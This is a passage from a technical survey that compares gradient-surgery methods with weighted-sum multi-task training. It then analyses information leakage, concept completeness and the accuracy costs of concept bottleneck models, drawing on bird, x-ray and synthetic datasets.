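*Careful with that Scalpel* (Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) develops one-sided projection into a method called Bloop, which is meant to find the parameters with the lowest auxiliary loss among all those that minimise the main loss. Bloop keeps only the part of the auxiliary gradient that is perpendicular to the main gradient, so it discards the parallel part whether the two gradients agree or conflict. Because gradients computed on small batches are noisy, it projects against a moving average of the main gradient. *FairBranch* (Roy, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler rule for models with an added fairness loss, setting the weight on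 that loss to zero whenever a task's fairness gradient opposes its accuracy gradient. In the example, this rule would give (3, 1).

One-sided projection does not fully protect the main task. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which applies projection to two reward signals for AI agents, cautions that projection identities describe local geometry and do not ensure improvement over steps of finite size. The optimiser can also undo the projection, a problem that *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) investigates. Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient according to its recent size. If it divides the second coordinate by three and leaves the first alone, the combined gradient (2.6, 2.2) becomes (2.6, 0.73), and progress on the species task is 8.5. The task gradient alone would become (3, 0.33) and make progress of 9.3, so adding the concept gradient slows the species task despite the projection.

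Stopping the gradient gives a much stronger guarantee. If the concept branch is a side branch, the backbone trains exactly as it would have without concepts, so the concept loss can't interfere with it. But nothing then trains the backbone to represent the concepts, and the concept head can use only what the hidden state already contains. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses this approach, learning a projection from an existing backbone's features to concepts. *TRACE* (2026), a bottleneck model that assesses brain tumours from 3D scans, compromises by training the encoder on both the concept and task losses for the first 50 epochs (passes through the data), then freezing it.

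### Whether conflict causes negative transfer

On DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, Jiang and colleagues found no strong correlation between the cosine of two tasks' gradients and the transfer gain. For each comparison, they took one joint step from the same half-trained network, with a given weight on the second task. Negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. These results weaken the case for gradient surgery, which would be a promising remedy if negative transfer came mostly from conflict.

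They then replaced the second task with a penalty on large weights and saw a similar pattern. Such a penalty pulls every weight towards zero, so it often opposes the task gradient, but engineers routinely use it because it reduces overfitting. A conflicting concept loss could help a small classifier in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues found that a better predictor was how far the second task shifted the training data away from the test data. Their remedy, ForkMerge, therefore uses validation performance and ignores gradient angles. It copies the network, trains one copy on the main task and the other on both tasks, and after a set number of steps takes a weighted average of their parameters. It chooses the weight on the jointly trained copy that gives the best main-task performance on held-out data, then repeats the cycle. If the second task only harms the main one, that weight can fall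 to zero. This suits an auxiliary task meant only to help the main one, but a developer who needs the concepts for their own sake could end up with a capable model that has learned little about them.

In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) distinguished the effect of gradient conflict on how well training reduces the loss from its effect on generalisation. They chose a few of the CIFAR-100 tasks as targets, trained each alongside random sets of other tasks, and measured how closely the target's gradient matched the combined gradient of all the tasks. Greater conflict went with sharper minima and other properties that researchers associate with poor generalisation, but it had almost no correlation with test accuracy. In fish classification, the set of partner tasks with the most conflict gave the best accuracy.

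Their comparison of single-task and joint training also suggests that the harm begins early. At equal training loss, the two differed in test accuracy within a few epochs, when the loss was still far above its final value. In another experiment, they split a set of clothing images in half and treated the halves as separate tasks. Training on both halves together helped, but it became harmful when they scrambled the second half's labels. Both effects appeared while the training loss was more than a thousand times its final level, so they could not be explained by a failure to finish minimising the loss.

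Examples on which the tasks' gradients conflict may even be useful data. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) studies how to choose which examples to label next. Avoiding conflicting examples gave a score of 0.059, worse than the 0.076 from ignoring conflict.

There are two reasons not to dismiss conflict on this evidence. The first is that the tasks in Jiang and colleagues' experiments used different images, as did the CIFAR-100 tasks. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) argues that gradient similarity shows how tasks are related only if they share at least about 30% of their training examples. When tasks did share examples, similarity predicted the benefit of joint training with a correlation of 0.71, or about half of the variance. Concept and species labels usually describe the same photographs, so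 the angle between their gradients may be more informative than the earlier results suggest. But even if conflict predicts harm, it may not cause it, and removing the conflicting component of the gradient would not make two badly matched tasks compatible.

The other reason concerns overfitting. Mueller and colleagues studied small datasets that a network can fit almost perfectly, so a lower training loss doesn't necessarily improve test performance. A language model that sees most of its text only once has little opportunity to overfit, and anything that slows the fall in training loss adds almost directly to its loss offset. For such models, the effect of conflict on optimisation could matter a great deal, even if its effect on generalisation does not. Large translation models provide a good test of whether surgery would help.

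### Is a tuned weighted sum good enough?

Scalarization, training on a fixed weighted sum of the losses, is the obvious alternative to surgery. Koh and colleagues' joint training is an example, with λ as the weight. The standard way to compare methods is by their Pareto front, the set of results for which no available model does better on one task without doing worse on another. A method improves on scalarization if it reaches points beyond the front produced by varying the weights.

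In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) ran this comparison on translation from English into French and Chinese, with about 41 million and 26 million training examples respectively. The models overfitted very little, which makes the results more relevant to language models than results from small image classifiers. They tested PCGrad and four other specialised methods, tuning the learning rate for each. Every method's results fell on the trade-off front already obtained with fixed weights. PCGrad's implicit task weights hardly changed during most runs, so it behaved much like scalarization.

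Gradient surgery also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to about 5, because it computes a separate gradient for each task. An ordinary network four times as deep trained at roughly the same speed as the small network with surgery, and it gave better trade-offs across the whole front. A developer trying to reduce the capability loss would have done better to use the extra compute for a bigger backbone.

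Kurin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler baseline, the unweighted sum of the task losses. With standard safeguards against overfitting, such as dropout, no specialised method consistently beat the unweighted sum. Their most relevant test for concept supervision used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which the 40 tasks are to predict yes-or-no attributes such as "eyeglasses", much like the concepts in a concept bottleneck. Yu and colleagues had reported an average error of 8.69% for PCGrad on CelebA, against 8.95% for a rival method. In Kurin and colleagues' experiments, the differences between methods were within the noise, and PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the unweighted sum. On the set of 50 robotics tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the unweighted sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

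Poor tuning probably explains part of why the original comparisons favoured surgery. Xin and colleagues found that shifting a coarse grid of learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. Kurin and colleagues add that PCGrad can act as a regulariser. With two tasks, it stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if the summed loss could still fall. Stopping short in this way can reduce overfitting. Mueller and colleagues also saw specialised methods stop short, but this had little relation to which tasks improved.

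Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical argument for specialised methods in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They analysed linear networks in which k tasks share q hidden units. If q is at least k, the tasks need not compete, so the Pareto front is a single point and any positive weights reach it. If q is smaller, the achievable results form several intersecting curved surfaces. Some balanced trade-offs lie where these surfaces meet, and no choice of weights reaches them, because moving along one surface or another always improves the weighted sum.

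This limit does not affect the simplest concept model. With one unit and two tasks, as in the 60-degree example, each trade-off between the main task and the concept corresponds to some λ. With three tasks, the limit can apply if the main task is positively related to two concepts that are negatively related to each other. Reversing the signs of tasks cannot make all three positively related, and Hu and colleagues prove that the front then spreads over more than one surface. A model with more concepts than hidden units could therefore have trade-offs that scalarization misses. But these are balanced trade-offs, and a developer who wants to lose as little capability as possible is looking for one that favours the main task.

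Work since 2025 has narrowed the dispute without settling it. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that scalarization often matches or beats specialised methods in practice, and treats finding good weights as the main problem because it normally takes many training runs. It uses measurements from the specialised methods to choose the weights within a single run. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) reports a method that matches or beats gradient-based ones on pairs of small image-classification tasks with no extra computation. Those tasks conflict only weakly, so the result is limited evidence about severe interference.

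*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies PCGrad separately to each module of a language model during reinforcement learning on several domains. Conflict varied widely between modules, so a single projection for the whole network can remove useful parts of the gradient from modules where the tasks agree. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that tasks interfere much more in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. If this argument extends to concept training, which is also supervised, concept losses are more prone to conflict than reinforcement learning objectives.

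### Gradients in concept models

No published study seems to measure the angle between concept and task gradients in a concept bottleneck, or to project one against the other. Most developers use scalarization, which combines the losses into a weighted sum. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, and Madsen and colleagues weight the concept loss and two further losses against the language-modelling loss.

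A few studies come close. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses running averages to rescale the concept loss in proportion to the classification loss. If the classification loss averages 2 and the concept loss 0.1, the concept loss is multiplied by 20. This keeps one loss from dwarfing the other but does not change the directions of their gradients. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) tracks how far wrong labels shift the concept gradients but leaves out the task loss. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) includes an option to stop gradients in a loss that penalises concept corrections when they make the output worse. With this option, that loss can adjust the bypass and the task head but cannot directly alter the concept encoder, which the ordinary task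 and concept losses both still update.

The nearest measurement comes from *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026), which examines a model that learns to write radiology reports alongside clinical constraint tasks that resemble concepts. The paper treats a negative ratio of 53.8% between the gradients of the two kinds of task as confirmation of an intrinsic conflict. If that ratio is the share of measurements with a negative cosine, it is weak evidence, because the cosine between two unrelated gradients would be negative about half the time. The size of the negative cosines would be more informative than their frequency.

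Near-perpendicular gradients may be common. In *TRINITY* (2026), which trains a model to find highlights in videos, the gradients of three losses opposed one another early in training and then settled at a cosine near zero. A method for aligning them smoothed the early fluctuations but did not change where they settled. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) shows that the change surgery makes shrinks to zero as the dot product does, and reports only marginal gains from surgery in experiments. If concept and task gradients behave like this, surgery on a concept model would make only a small correction at the start of training.

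### Why surgery cannot replace missing information

Gradient surgery changes the path that training takes through the possible parameter values but does not add to those values, so it cannot create capacity. In the network with one hidden unit and two target vectors 60 degrees apart, rotating the unit's direction towards one vector rotates it away from the other, so the two gradients are exactly opposite. PCGrad cancels both, and training stops wherever the direction is at that point. One-sided projection cancels only the concept gradient, so the unit rotates all the way to the main task's vector and the concept keeps an excess error of 0.75, the same result as setting λ to zero.

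Information missing from the concepts is even harder to recover. Without leakage, a strict bottleneck confuses two sparrow species that share all 112 attributes. This happens even with sequential training, where there is no gradient conflict for surgery to remove. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) suggests that such losses matter in practice. A single linear layer applied directly to image features identified bird species with 81.19% accuracy, and the paper attributes part of bottleneck models' lower accuracy to information lost between those features and the concepts.

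In a jointly trained bottleneck, surgery could raise accuracy through leakage, which occurs when a concept variable carries information beyond its named concept. Suppose the species loss would fall if the "wing colour" variable also carried a hint about the beak. The hint would make the variable less accurate about wing colour, so the concept gradient would conflict with the species gradient. One-sided projection in favour of the species task removes the part of the concept gradient that opposes the hint. Species accuracy may then rise, but the variable will no longer represent only wing colour. Tests of surgery on a bottleneck should therefore measure leakage as well as accuracy.

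## What a bottleneck loses when its concepts are incomplete

If a strict bottleneck's concepts leave out information, neither gradient surgery nor a larger backbone can recover it. Information theory gives the exact size of this loss and explains why it often doesn't show up in a trained model's accuracy.

### The lowest loss a bottleneck can reach

Let X be the input, Y the correct output and C the values of the concepts. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before seeing anything, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing X. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y. I(X;Y|C) is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows C.

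Suppose the head receives some variable V. Its average log loss is then H(Y|V) plus a penalty, never negative, for the mismatch between the head's probabilities and the true probabilities of Y given V. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses this decomposition to show that the lowest achievable loss is H(Y|V), which a perfect head reaches. For an unconstrained network V is X, and for a strict bottleneck V is C. If the concepts are a function of the input, anyone who knows X also knows C, so H(Y|X) equals H(Y|X,C). The bottleneck therefore raises the lowest achievable loss by

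H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) = I(X;Y|C)

A bottleneck with incomplete concepts loses the information that the input still contains about the output once every concept is known. This loss does not depend on the size of the network, so only better concepts or a path that bypasses them can reduce it.

Suppose a photograph always distinguishes four equally likely bird species, but the bottleneck has only one concept, "crest", which is true of two of them. H(Y|X) is zero. Knowing the concept leaves two equally likely species, so H(Y|C) is one bit, or 0.69 nats. The best head gives each of the two a probability of one half, and its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. A second concept would recover the missing bit if it separated the species within each pair, but would recover none of it if it were true of the same two species as "crest", so the number of concepts is a poor guide to what they cover.

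Incomplete concepts can make a bottleneck's predictions worse without lowering its accuracy. Suppose the output is yes or no, and "yes" has a probability of 0.9 for half the inputs and 0.6 for the rest, but no concept separates the two halves. A strict bottleneck has to give "yes" a probability of 0.75 every time. Both it and an unconstrained model would guess "yes" on every input and be right 75% of the time, but the bottleneck's log loss would be about 0.06 nats higher. Language models are usually in this position, because several next tokens are plausible at most points in a text.

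### Measuring completeness

Concept completeness is the degree to which the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the output. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), measure it as

completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

The score is 1 when the input adds nothing to the concepts and 0 when the concepts are useless. In the four-species example it is one bit out of two, or 0.5. The increase in log loss is one minus the score, multiplied by the denominator, so it can be large even when the score is high. With 200 equally likely species that photographs always distinguish, the denominator is 7.6 bits. A completeness of 0.9 then adds 0.76 bits of log loss, and the best possible head gives the correct species a geometric mean probability of only about 0.59.

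To estimate the score, Havasi and colleagues train a model with a bypass and compare its loss when the bypass works normally with its loss when the bypass values are replaced by a small extra network's predictions from the concepts alone. The estimate depends on the head as well as the concepts because, as Debot and Marra note, a model with a linear head may rely on its bypass even when the concept set is complete.

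On the bird dataset, the score reached 1 while the accuracy of predicting species from the true concept labels was still rising. Havasi and colleagues explain that some labels contain information missing from the photograph, such as the colour of a belly that is out of view. The labels are therefore not a function of the input, and the formula above needs a correction for the extra information. A finished model uses its own concept predictions instead of those labels. These predictions depend only on the photograph, so the formula holds with them in place of C.

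The two sparrow species that share all 112 attributes are hypothetical. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, each species in Koh and colleagues' version of the dataset has a unique attribute profile, so the full set is complete by construction. Researchers who want to study incompleteness in it have to delete attributes, and the results depend heavily on how many they delete.

### How leakage gets round the limit

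The limit assumes that each concept variable carries only its concept. But most bottlenecks pass the head a probability, known as a soft concept, which can carry more information than a yes or no.

In the four-species example, suppose the model gives "crest" a probability of 0.9 for one crested species and 0.8 for the other, and 0.1 and 0.2 for the two species without crests. Every concept prediction is right at a threshold of 0.5, but a head that uses the exact probabilities can identify all four species, which raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. The "crest" variable now also encodes which crested or uncrested species it is. If someone corrects 0.9 to 1, that extra information is lost and accuracy on that species can fall.

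Joint training encourages this leak because it lowers the total loss. Compared with full confidence, the hedged probabilities raise the concept loss by about 0.16 nats on average but lower the task loss by 0.69, so the total falls for any concept weight λ below about 4.2. If the model uses 0.99 and 0.98 instead, the concept loss rises by only 0.015 nats, and the total falls for any λ up to about 46. With a higher λ, a fainter signal still lowers the total loss, although at some point noise or a simple head will stop the model from using it.

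*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

where Ĉ is the soft concepts and C the hard ones, meaning plain yes-or-no values. Since Ĉ is computed from the input, this quantity can never exceed I(X;Y|C), the cost of incompleteness. With correct hard concepts and a perfect head, the loss gap that remains is the cost of incompleteness minus the leakage. In the example, that is one bit minus one bit. A gap of zero is thus what a complete concept set would give, and also what a badly incomplete one gives if it leaks enough.

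### Early demonstrations

Margeloiu and colleagues had reported leakage under joint training and suggested training the concept predictor without reference to the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this does not prevent leakage. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and the concept labels held no information. A sequentially trained model scored 69%, when it should have scored 50%.

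This happens because a predicted probability varies with the input's distance from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Even when the answer is always "not four", the degree of confidence retains some information about how the images are arranged, and the head learns to use it. Competition between losses cannot explain this, because the training was sequential.

In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The bottleneck had concepts for the signs of only two of them. If those two signs agree, they determine the answer, but if they differ, the answer depends on the third sign, so the best possible accuracy from the two concepts alone is 75%. A network trained on the true concept labels reached exactly 75%, while the jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90% for every λ up to 0.1. Adding a spare unlabelled unit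 to absorb the missing concept did not stop the named concepts from carrying extra information, because the spare unit did not reliably learn the third sign.

A third example shows how leakage can make the measured loss in capability smaller. On an artificial dataset with three concepts, a network with direct access to the features was 99.3% accurate and a sequential bottleneck was 95.9% accurate, a loss of 3.4 percentage points. But the true concept labels supported an accuracy of only 74.5%, so a bottleneck that used only the information its concepts were named for would have lost about 25 points.

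### Hard concepts and what they lose

An obvious remedy for leakage is to pass only hard concepts to the label predictor. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* takes this approach and examines why hard models are less accurate than soft ones. Part of the gap comes from incomplete concept sets, which soft models can compensate for through leakage. The rest comes from predicting each concept separately.

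Suppose an animal with either fur or scales is half hidden, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. A hard model that draws the two values independently will draw both or neither half of the time. A soft model avoids this problem because its head can learn what the pair of probabilities means. Havasi and colleagues fix the hard model with an autoregressive predictor, which predicts each concept from the input and the concepts already drawn, so it can rule out scales after drawing fur.

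With all 112 bird attributes, the best soft model identified the species in 82.7% of photographs, compared with 81.7% for the autoregressive hard model and 79.5% for a plain hard model. The concept set was complete, so missing concepts don't explain these differences. The autoregressive model got every attribute right in 81.4% of photographs, compared with 47.9% for the best soft model. When Havasi and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01, the soft model still identified the species in 82.1% of photographs but got every attribute right in only 0.1%.

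The one-point gap between the best soft model and the autoregressive one probably understates the remedy's disadvantage, because the hard models had a two-layer head while the soft ones had a single linear layer. The autoregressive bird model also took about five times as long to train, according to approximate reported times. For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues add a bypass of unnamed binary variables, which brought accuracy back to the level of the leaky model.

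Hard values do not guarantee meaningful concepts either. Mahinpei and colleagues split digit images with random planes, which correspond to nothing a person could name, and used the side of each plane an image fell on as a hard concept. One concept predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 56% accuracy, and 100 of them reached 78%. The soft versions reached 92%. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant hard concepts can pass unintended information to the head. A long enough list of attributes works as a code, since eight arbitrary yes-or-no values are enough to give each of 200 species its own pattern.

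### Scores for leakage

Accuracy alone cannot show how much a model leaks. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores that can. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the output than the true concept does. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* writes them, for concepts i and j, as

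CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i;y) − I(c_i;y)] / H(y))

ICL_ij = max(0, [I(ĉ_i;ĉ_j) − I(c_i;c_j)] / √(H(ĉ_i) · H(ĉ_j)))

In the four-species example, the leaky "crest" variable carries two bits of information about the species, while the true concept carries one. H(y) is two bits, so CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

An example from Havasi and colleagues illustrates both scores. Cats and dogs all have fur and tails, so these two concepts cannot tell them apart. If a model gives "fur" 0.9 and "tail" 0.8 for every cat, but "fur" 0.8 and "tail" 0.9 for every dog, each variable identifies the animal, which the true concept cannot do, so CTL is 1 for both. Each variable also determines the other, although the true concepts never vary, so ICL is 1 as well.

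Parisini and colleagues report that the two scores strongly predict how a model behaves when people correct its concepts, and do so better than earlier measures. They also found that concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, leak information between concepts. These models also leak information about the task by design, because a vector can encode it.

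The scores consider concepts singly or in pairs, so both could miss a hint split between two variables that are each uninformative alone. They also don't measure whether the model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed them for four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck had a CTL of 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098 and a probabilistic variant 0.108. An energy-based model scored best, at 0.002, but only because it predicts the output from the image and not from its concepts.

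Parisini and colleagues use their framework to identify the main causes of leakage and to draw up guidelines for designers. The experiments described above suggest four causes to look for. When a concept is missing, training can push the model to encode its information in the units for other concepts. In Mahinpei and colleagues' three-number task, the named units predicted the third sign with an AUC of about 0.75 when its concept was missing and about 0.65 when it was present. A low λ penalises this leakage only weakly, and vector representations can carry more of it. A concept predictor that ignores correlations between concepts can also lead to leakage, even when the concept set is complete. A designer can respond by extending the concept list, raising λ, using the simplest representation that works and modelling the concepts jointly.

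### Telling complete concepts from leaky ones

A small accuracy gap may mean that the concepts suffice or that they leak, and the accuracy of the concept predictions cannot distinguish the two. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports results on two sets of computer-generated images where every model predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy. Ordinary bottlenecks also predicted the object's shape almost perfectly. Models restricted to hard concepts reached only 24% and 30% accuracy on shape, so nearly all of the ordinary bottlenecks' success came from leakage.

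Switching to hard concepts helps test for leakage, but a drop in accuracy doesn't prove it. A probability can legitimately reflect doubt about a half-hidden wing, and rounding discards that doubt. A hard model may also lose accuracy because it predicts its concepts independently, as Havasi and colleagues' results on the complete bird set show. Their autoregressive model doesn't predict concepts independently, so it is a better control than plain rounding.

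Independent training keeps the head from learning a code hidden in the concept probabilities, because the head learns only from true concept labels. The digit experiment shows that sequential training does not prevent this. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that independent training lowers performance because the concept predictor and the head cannot adapt to each other. Some of the drop therefore comes from the training method rather than the concepts.

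Interventions, in which people replace a model's concept predictions with the true values, also test for leakage. If accuracy falls as they do this, the predictions were carrying information other than the concepts. Havasi and colleagues saw this in jointly trained soft models, which still made mistakes with every concept corrected. But leaky models can also pass this test, as Espinosa Zarlenga showed by training some whose accuracy rose steadily with each correction.

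The most decisive test for leakage compares the model with a head trained and tested on the true concept labels. If the labels are a function of the input, no leak-free bottleneck can beat the best such head, so a model that does must be using information from elsewhere. On Mahinpei and colleagues' artificial dataset, a model reached 95.9% when the labels supported only 74.5%, which is clear evidence of leakage. The test can't detect leakage on the full bird set, because the labels there identify every species and the ceiling is 100%.

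An experimenter can also make the concepts uninformative by design, so that the accuracy they should give is known in advance. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) uses such datasets. Soft concepts still gave high accuracy, while hard concepts reduced it to about 50%, the level expected from uninformative concepts.

### What leak-resistant designs cost

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the widest comparison of accuracy with and without leakage. It leaves out some of the relevant concepts in each of five datasets, keeping, for example, 12 of the 27 groups of bird attributes. The last column shows the paper's own "minimal" bottleneck, which adds a loss term to discourage leakage, here at the strongest of three settings.

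| Dataset | Unconstrained | Ordinary bottleneck | Hard autoregressive | Minimal, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (generated objects) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (generated scenes) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 72.1% | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 77.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.6% | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

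The ordinary bottleneck does not appear to reduce performance on any dataset. Blocking leakage lowers it by 70 points or more on the generated images, where the remaining concepts provide little information about the answer, and by about 1.6 to 4 points on the photographs.

The smaller figures need caution. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* also measures how much the concept variables reduce uncertainty about the omitted attributes. On CIFAR-10, the reduction was 18.5% for the ordinary bottleneck and 17.6% for the strongest minimal one. Most of the leakage evidently remained, so the 1.6-point loss does not estimate what a bottleneck without leakage would lose. A different hard model with the same concepts scored 62.3% on CIFAR-10, nearly seven points below the autoregressive one, so the choice of design can matter as much as the missing information.

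Some results suggest that reducing leakage leaves accuracy unchanged or even improves it. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises excess information in the concepts and reports higher accuracy than standard bottlenecks, with a large improvement on aPY, a varied image dataset. This could happen if the penalty reduces overfitting or if the concepts were already nearly complete. The penalty cannot bring a truly strict bottleneck below the floor set by I(X;Y|C).

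Deleting more concepts makes the accuracy loss far larger. Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, from 7 of the 28 groups. An independently trained bottleneck identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3%. Missing information explains only part of this gap of almost 26 points, because independent training also leaves the head unprepared for errors in the predicted concepts. Still, the gap is many times the loss that the table shows for birds with 12 groups.

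### Whether leakage is worth removing

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from results like these that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because real concept sets are almost always incomplete and few people will accept a much less accurate model. For leakage to be "benign", the representation must preserve all the information the input carries about the output beyond the concepts, and it must keep the information about each concept in the part that an intervention changes.

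Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures the task error after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. This encourages the head to rely on the concept variables for what they name and on the other units only for the rest. The model with 500 unlabelled units and this term predicted concepts about as well as the independently trained bottleneck. Of the five units that mattered most for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, close to the 4.5 shared by two independently trained bottlenecks that differed only in random seed. Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0.

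This is good evidence that a model can leak and still respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that nothing important is lost. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with an incomplete concept set, even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions, but this seems to confuse the prediction with the correct answer. A strict bottleneck may be unable to tell two sparrows apart, yet its named concepts account for everything it does predict. That is not guaranteed in a model with 500 unnamed units, however well it uses its 22 named concepts. Debot and Marra make the related argument that requiring a model to use its concepts is weaker than requiring it to stop relying on its bypass.

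Which requirement matters depends on what the concepts are for. A radiologist who wants to correct a misread bone spur needs the correction to take effect, and benign leakage allows that. An auditor who needs to rule out the influence of a patient's race needs to know that only the concepts reach the output. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make interventions much less reliable when the data change, and that it can encourage a model to exploit spurious correlations, but treats the second problem as a general one for neural networks. That does little to help the auditor, for whom the relevant measure of the capability tax is the accuracy lost by a bottleneck that blocks leakage.

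## Measured costs in concept-based classifiers

Few studies report how much accuracy a leak-free bottleneck loses. Most compare an ordinary bottleneck, which may leak, with a network trained without concepts. Koh and colleagues made this comparison on two tasks in 2020 and found that the bottleneck reduced error on knee x-rays but increased it on birds.

### Knee x-rays and birds

In the x-ray task, a network graded arthritis severity on a four-level scale. The dataset had 36,369 examples, and radiologists had scored ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bird task used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with the 112 attributes as concepts. The attribute labels for individual photographs were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave all its birds the same labels.

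They started from pretrained vision networks and trained bottlenecks independently, sequentially and jointly. For joint training, they chose the concept weight λ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. This weight was 1 for x-rays and 0.01 for birds. The bird weight has more effect than its size suggests because it multiplies the sum of 112 concept losses.

| Model | X-ray error (grades) | Bird species error |
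|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network with the narrow layer | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network without it | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| Side branch (multi-task control) | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The x-ray figures are root mean square errors, so lower is better in both columns. On x-rays, the sequential and joint bottlenecks beat the standard network by more than the variation between random seeds. On birds, the joint bottleneck's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than that of the standard network with the same narrow layer, and the sequential bottleneck's was 6.8 points higher. That makes the sequential model's error rate 39% higher than the standard network's, though Koh and colleagues call the results comparable.

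The x-ray concepts suit their task unusually well because radiologists use the same features to assign the arthritis grade, so the concept list comes close to defining the output. The bird attributes also identify every species, at least as Koh and colleagues label them, so missing concepts cannot explain the sequential model's extra errors. Those errors probably come from mistakes in predicting the attributes. The model got 3.4% of attributes wrong, or nearly four per photograph, and a few wrong attributes can be enough to confuse one sparrow species with another.

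Joint training recovered 4.4 of the 6.8 points by letting the species loss adjust the concept variables, possibly through leakage. On x-rays, such adjustments were harmful when λ was too small. At λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

### The concept loss and the bottleneck

The side-branch control separates the effect of the added loss from that of the bottleneck. Compared with the standard network without the narrow layer, the side branch cut the bird error from 17.3% to 16.2% and the x-ray error from 0.443 to 0.425. Adding the loss therefore caused no negative transfer on either task.

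Routing the output through the concepts raised the bird error from 16.2% to 19.9% with joint training and to 24.3% with sequential training. The bottleneck itself therefore added 3.7 or 8.1 percentage points of error, more than the increase over the standard network's error. On x-rays, the bottleneck's error was slightly lower than the side branch's, but the difference was within the noise.

These datasets were small, and Caruana's account predicts that extra labels should help in that case. The control therefore shows that a concept loss can be harmless or useful, but it doesn't show how the loss affects a network that already has abundant data.

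The sequential x-ray bottleneck also needed fewer images, performing about as well with about a quarter of the data as the standard network did with all of it. Each image came with ten concept labels as well as a grade, so the bottleneck still trained on more labels in total than the standard network. Using fewer images helps when they are hard to obtain and a doctor is already looking at each one. On birds, the joint and standard models were more accurate than the other bottlenecks at every dataset size, and the joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard one when data were scarce.

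Koh and colleagues explain how a bottleneck can save data with a linear model in which the output depends on the input only through the concepts. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's excess error to the standard model's is at most

((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input dimensions, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the output and the concepts. If k is a tenth of d and the output is four times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.28. If the concepts are much noisier than the output, the bound approaches 1 and guarantees almost no benefit. The calculation assumes complete concepts, so it leaves out the main reason a bottleneck might do worse.

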